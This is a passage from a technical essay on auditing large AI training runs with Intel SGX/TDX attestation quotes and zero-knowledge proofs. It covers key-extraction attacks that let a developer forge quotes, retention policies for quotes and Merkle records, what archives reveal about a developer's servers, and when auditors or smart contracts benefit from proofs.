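Neither auditor can detect a false quote signed with a real machine's key. In September and October 2025, researchers published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that recover attestation signing keys from a server the attacker can physically access. SecurityWeek quotes the WireTap researchers as saying the key came "from a machine in fully trusted status". WireTap applied to SGX on older servers, and TEE.fail extended the attack to newer servers and to TDX. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6.

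WireTap forged quotes that passed Intel's own verification library. A guest program would accept them too, and the resulting proof would correctly show that the signatures and patch levels pass the checks, even if the training described in the quotes never happened.

*Physical integrity* puts the cost of the equipment at about $1,000 and reports that Intel cannot fix the weakness with a microcode update. Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside the scope of what their enclaves protect against. Cloud customers can reasonably argue that armed guards and biometric locks keep attackers away from the servers. These measures give less assurance to an auditor of a training run, because the developer under audit may own the building and employ the guards.

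Revoking a stolen key helps only once Intel learns of the theft, and a dishonest developer would not report it. The guest program requires 128 different machine identifiers, so the developer would need a key from each machine to forge the quotes. This makes forgery only somewhat harder, because the developer has all 128 machines and 60 days.

The auditor therefore needs evidence of who controls the servers, which quotes often do not contain. Google publishes the firmware for its TDX machines but does not sign a statement that a given machine is in its data centre, so someone could run the same firmware at home and produce quotes that look like Google's. Intel has specified a remedy, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs the identifier of each processor it controls. Intel had not released the tools for it when *Physical integrity* appeared.

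If the developer being audited rents its servers, an endorsement from the cloud provider would help the auditor, because a forgery would then require the provider's help or a breach of its security. If the developer owns the servers, its signature would add nothing to its own claim, and the auditor would have to inspect the site or use evidence from outside the enclaves, such as recordings of network traffic.

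### What a later judgement needs

Every proof contains a verdict based on one version of Intel's rules. If a run ends in May and Intel discloses a processor flaw in August, an auditor will want to know which hosts had the flaw, whether any had already installed the fix, and when.

The hardware model code shows whether the flaw applies to the hosts, and the version numbers show which of them had the fix. Some may well have had it before August, because Intel generally discloses a flaw only after a mitigation is available. The TCB evaluation data number shows that the old verdict predates the disclosure, but nobody can calculate a new verdict from it.

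A list of advisory IDs made in May cannot include an advisory published in August. But it shows which weaknesses Intel already knew about, so an auditor can check whether the training code contained the workarounds Intel called for in those advisories.

zkDCAP's journal lacks some of the version numbers. It includes the body of the quote, which for TDX contains one array of them, but not the sixteen component versions or the version of the provisioning certification enclave, because the checker reads those from the PCK certificate. An auditor with only this journal could tell that a later flaw affects the hardware model, but could not repeat Intel's comparison for the machine.

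For the worked run, the guest program could put the following record for each quote in its Merkle tree.

| Field | Bytes | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Host and interval numbers | 8 | Place the quote in the run |
| Measurement | 48 | Find hosts that ran code with a newly discovered fault |
| Report data | 64 | Connect the quote to its training record |
| Hardware model code | 6 | Find the right TCB info file |
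| Sixteen component versions | 16 | Repeat Intel's comparison |
| Provisioning certification enclave version | 2 | Repeat Intel's comparison |
| TDX version array | 16 | Judge the TDX module |
| Quoting enclave version | 2 | Judge the quoting enclave under a new identity file |
| PCK certificate serial number | 20 | Look for the machine on later revocation lists |
| TCB status at the time | 1 | Compare the old and new verdicts |
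| Hash of the whole quote | 32 | Match an archived quote to the proof |
| Random value | 16 | Stop outsiders from guessing the record |
| Total | 231 | |

Thousands of quotes share the same edition number, validity window and collateral hashes, so the program can write these values to the journal once for each set of files.

### Three retention policies

The simplest policy is to keep only the proof and its journal. A second policy adds the records in the table, whose Merkle root is in the journal. The third keeps the quotes and the collateral that the checker used. All three also need a copy of the verifier for the zkVM version that produced the proof, along with the guest program's source code and build instructions, because without these an auditor cannot tell which program the identifier refers to.

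| | Proof only | Proof and committed records | Proof, quotes and collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size for 184,320 quotes | about 1 kB | 43 MB | 128 MB, or 920 MB with repeated certificates |
| Size for 256 quotes | about 1 kB | 59 kB | 1.3 MB |
| Intel discloses a new flaw | Shows that the verdict is older than the flaw | Shows which hosts lacked the fix, and when | The same |
| Intel revokes a machine's certificate | Cannot show whether the machine took part | Shows whether it did | The same |
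| The checker had a fault | Cannot be checked again | Helps only if the fault concerns a stored field | A repaired checker can run on every quote |
| The zkVM was unsound | No evidence remains | The records lose their support | The quotes are still signed, and the developer can prove them again |
| What the auditor learns about the servers | What is in the journal | What the developer reveals from the records | Identity, model and patch level of every server |

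The sizes for 256 quotes apply if the hosts attest a key twice during the run and sign their hourly records with it. The auditor would then also need those records to check the training itself. The collateral adds little to the totals, since each set is a few text files, lists and certificates that should take up well under 100 kB.

Committed records are enough to answer most questions about patches. The developer can reveal individual records with membership proofs or run a second guest program over all of them. That program recalculates the Merkle root, compares it with the one in the original journal, and applies Intel's new TCB info to the stored versions. It could output a count of hosts by status, without details about individual servers. It verifies Intel's signatures on the new files but none on the quotes, so it mostly computes hashes. At the 10,000 cycles per record allowed in the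 worked run, it costs about 7 cents.

The weakness of this policy is that no hardware has signed the records, so only the original proof connects them to real quotes. If the zkVM or the checker turns out to have been faulty, the second proof is unreliable too. Only the quotes allow an independent check, and their 128 MB is little to store next to the 810 GB of a single large checkpoint.

Archived SGX and TDX quotes carry no date, so a developer who extracts a key after the run could sign quotes that appear to date from the run. If the developer publishes the Merkle root of each day's records during the run, a quote forged later will not match the hash in the tree. The archive should also include the collateral, because Intel may stop serving versions that are years old.

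The developer can keep the archive instead of the auditor, because the published roots would reveal any later changes. But the developer could claim to have lost a file that would count against it. The audit agreement should therefore treat a missing quote as a failed one, or the developer should deposit an encrypted copy of the archive with a third party.

### What the archive reveals

Anyone who holds the archived quotes can use the machine identifiers in the PCK certificates to count and track the developer's servers. They can also tell from the version numbers which patches each server lacks, and this information would be useful to an attacker.

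A Merkle root reveals none of this, but a membership proof includes the hashes of neighbouring records. Imamura notes that a hash hides its content only if nobody can guess it. Versions and statuses are easy to guess, so someone could check guesses against the hashes. Someone who already had a machine's quote could also test whether it belongs to the run. The random value in each record prevents both.

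Even with a proof, the auditor learns how many hosts took part in each interval, because the journal must include that number to show that no quote is missing. This reveals the size of the run but not which servers it used. A developer who wants to hide the number could prove only that it is within an agreed range, if the auditor accepts that.

A developer can also leak the quotes by using a proving network such as Succinct's or Boundless, which sends the work to other people's machines. Those machines ordinarily need the guest program's inputs, including the quotes, to run it. To keep its fleet confidential, the developer should therefore make the proof on its own GPUs, which a company that trains large models has plenty of, and choose a type of proof that hides its inputs.

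An ownership endorsement names the processor it covers, so publishing one as evidence of custody would reveal the processor's identity. To keep that identity secret, the guest program could take the endorsements as private inputs and check that every PCK certificate matches one. The journal would then contain only the name of the operator that signed the endorsements.

### When a proof is worth asking for

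An auditor who is allowed to see the quotes should ask for them. Quinn can check them all in under a minute and repeat the check years later without the developer's help. A proof would add the zkVM and its identifier to what Quinn has to trust, and would save very little work.

A smart contract does not have this option, because it cannot store 128 MB or afford hundreds of thousands of signature checks. It also cannot recheck a result unless someone sends it a new proof. Its owner therefore needs a way to withdraw acceptance after a disclosure, and, as Base's revocation fault showed, the contract must prevent a later proof from undoing that withdrawal.

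Proofs are also useful when many parties, such as customers, insurers and governments, want to check the same run. Each can verify the proof without relying on the others, and none receives a list of the developer's servers.

For most audits of large training runs, the developer could give the quotes to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish the proof, with its Merkle root, for everyone else. The auditor would check the quotes with a library unrelated to the guest program and confirm that they match the root. If the results differ, the guest program, the zkVM or the auditor's library has a fault, and the auditor can use the signed quotes to find out which.
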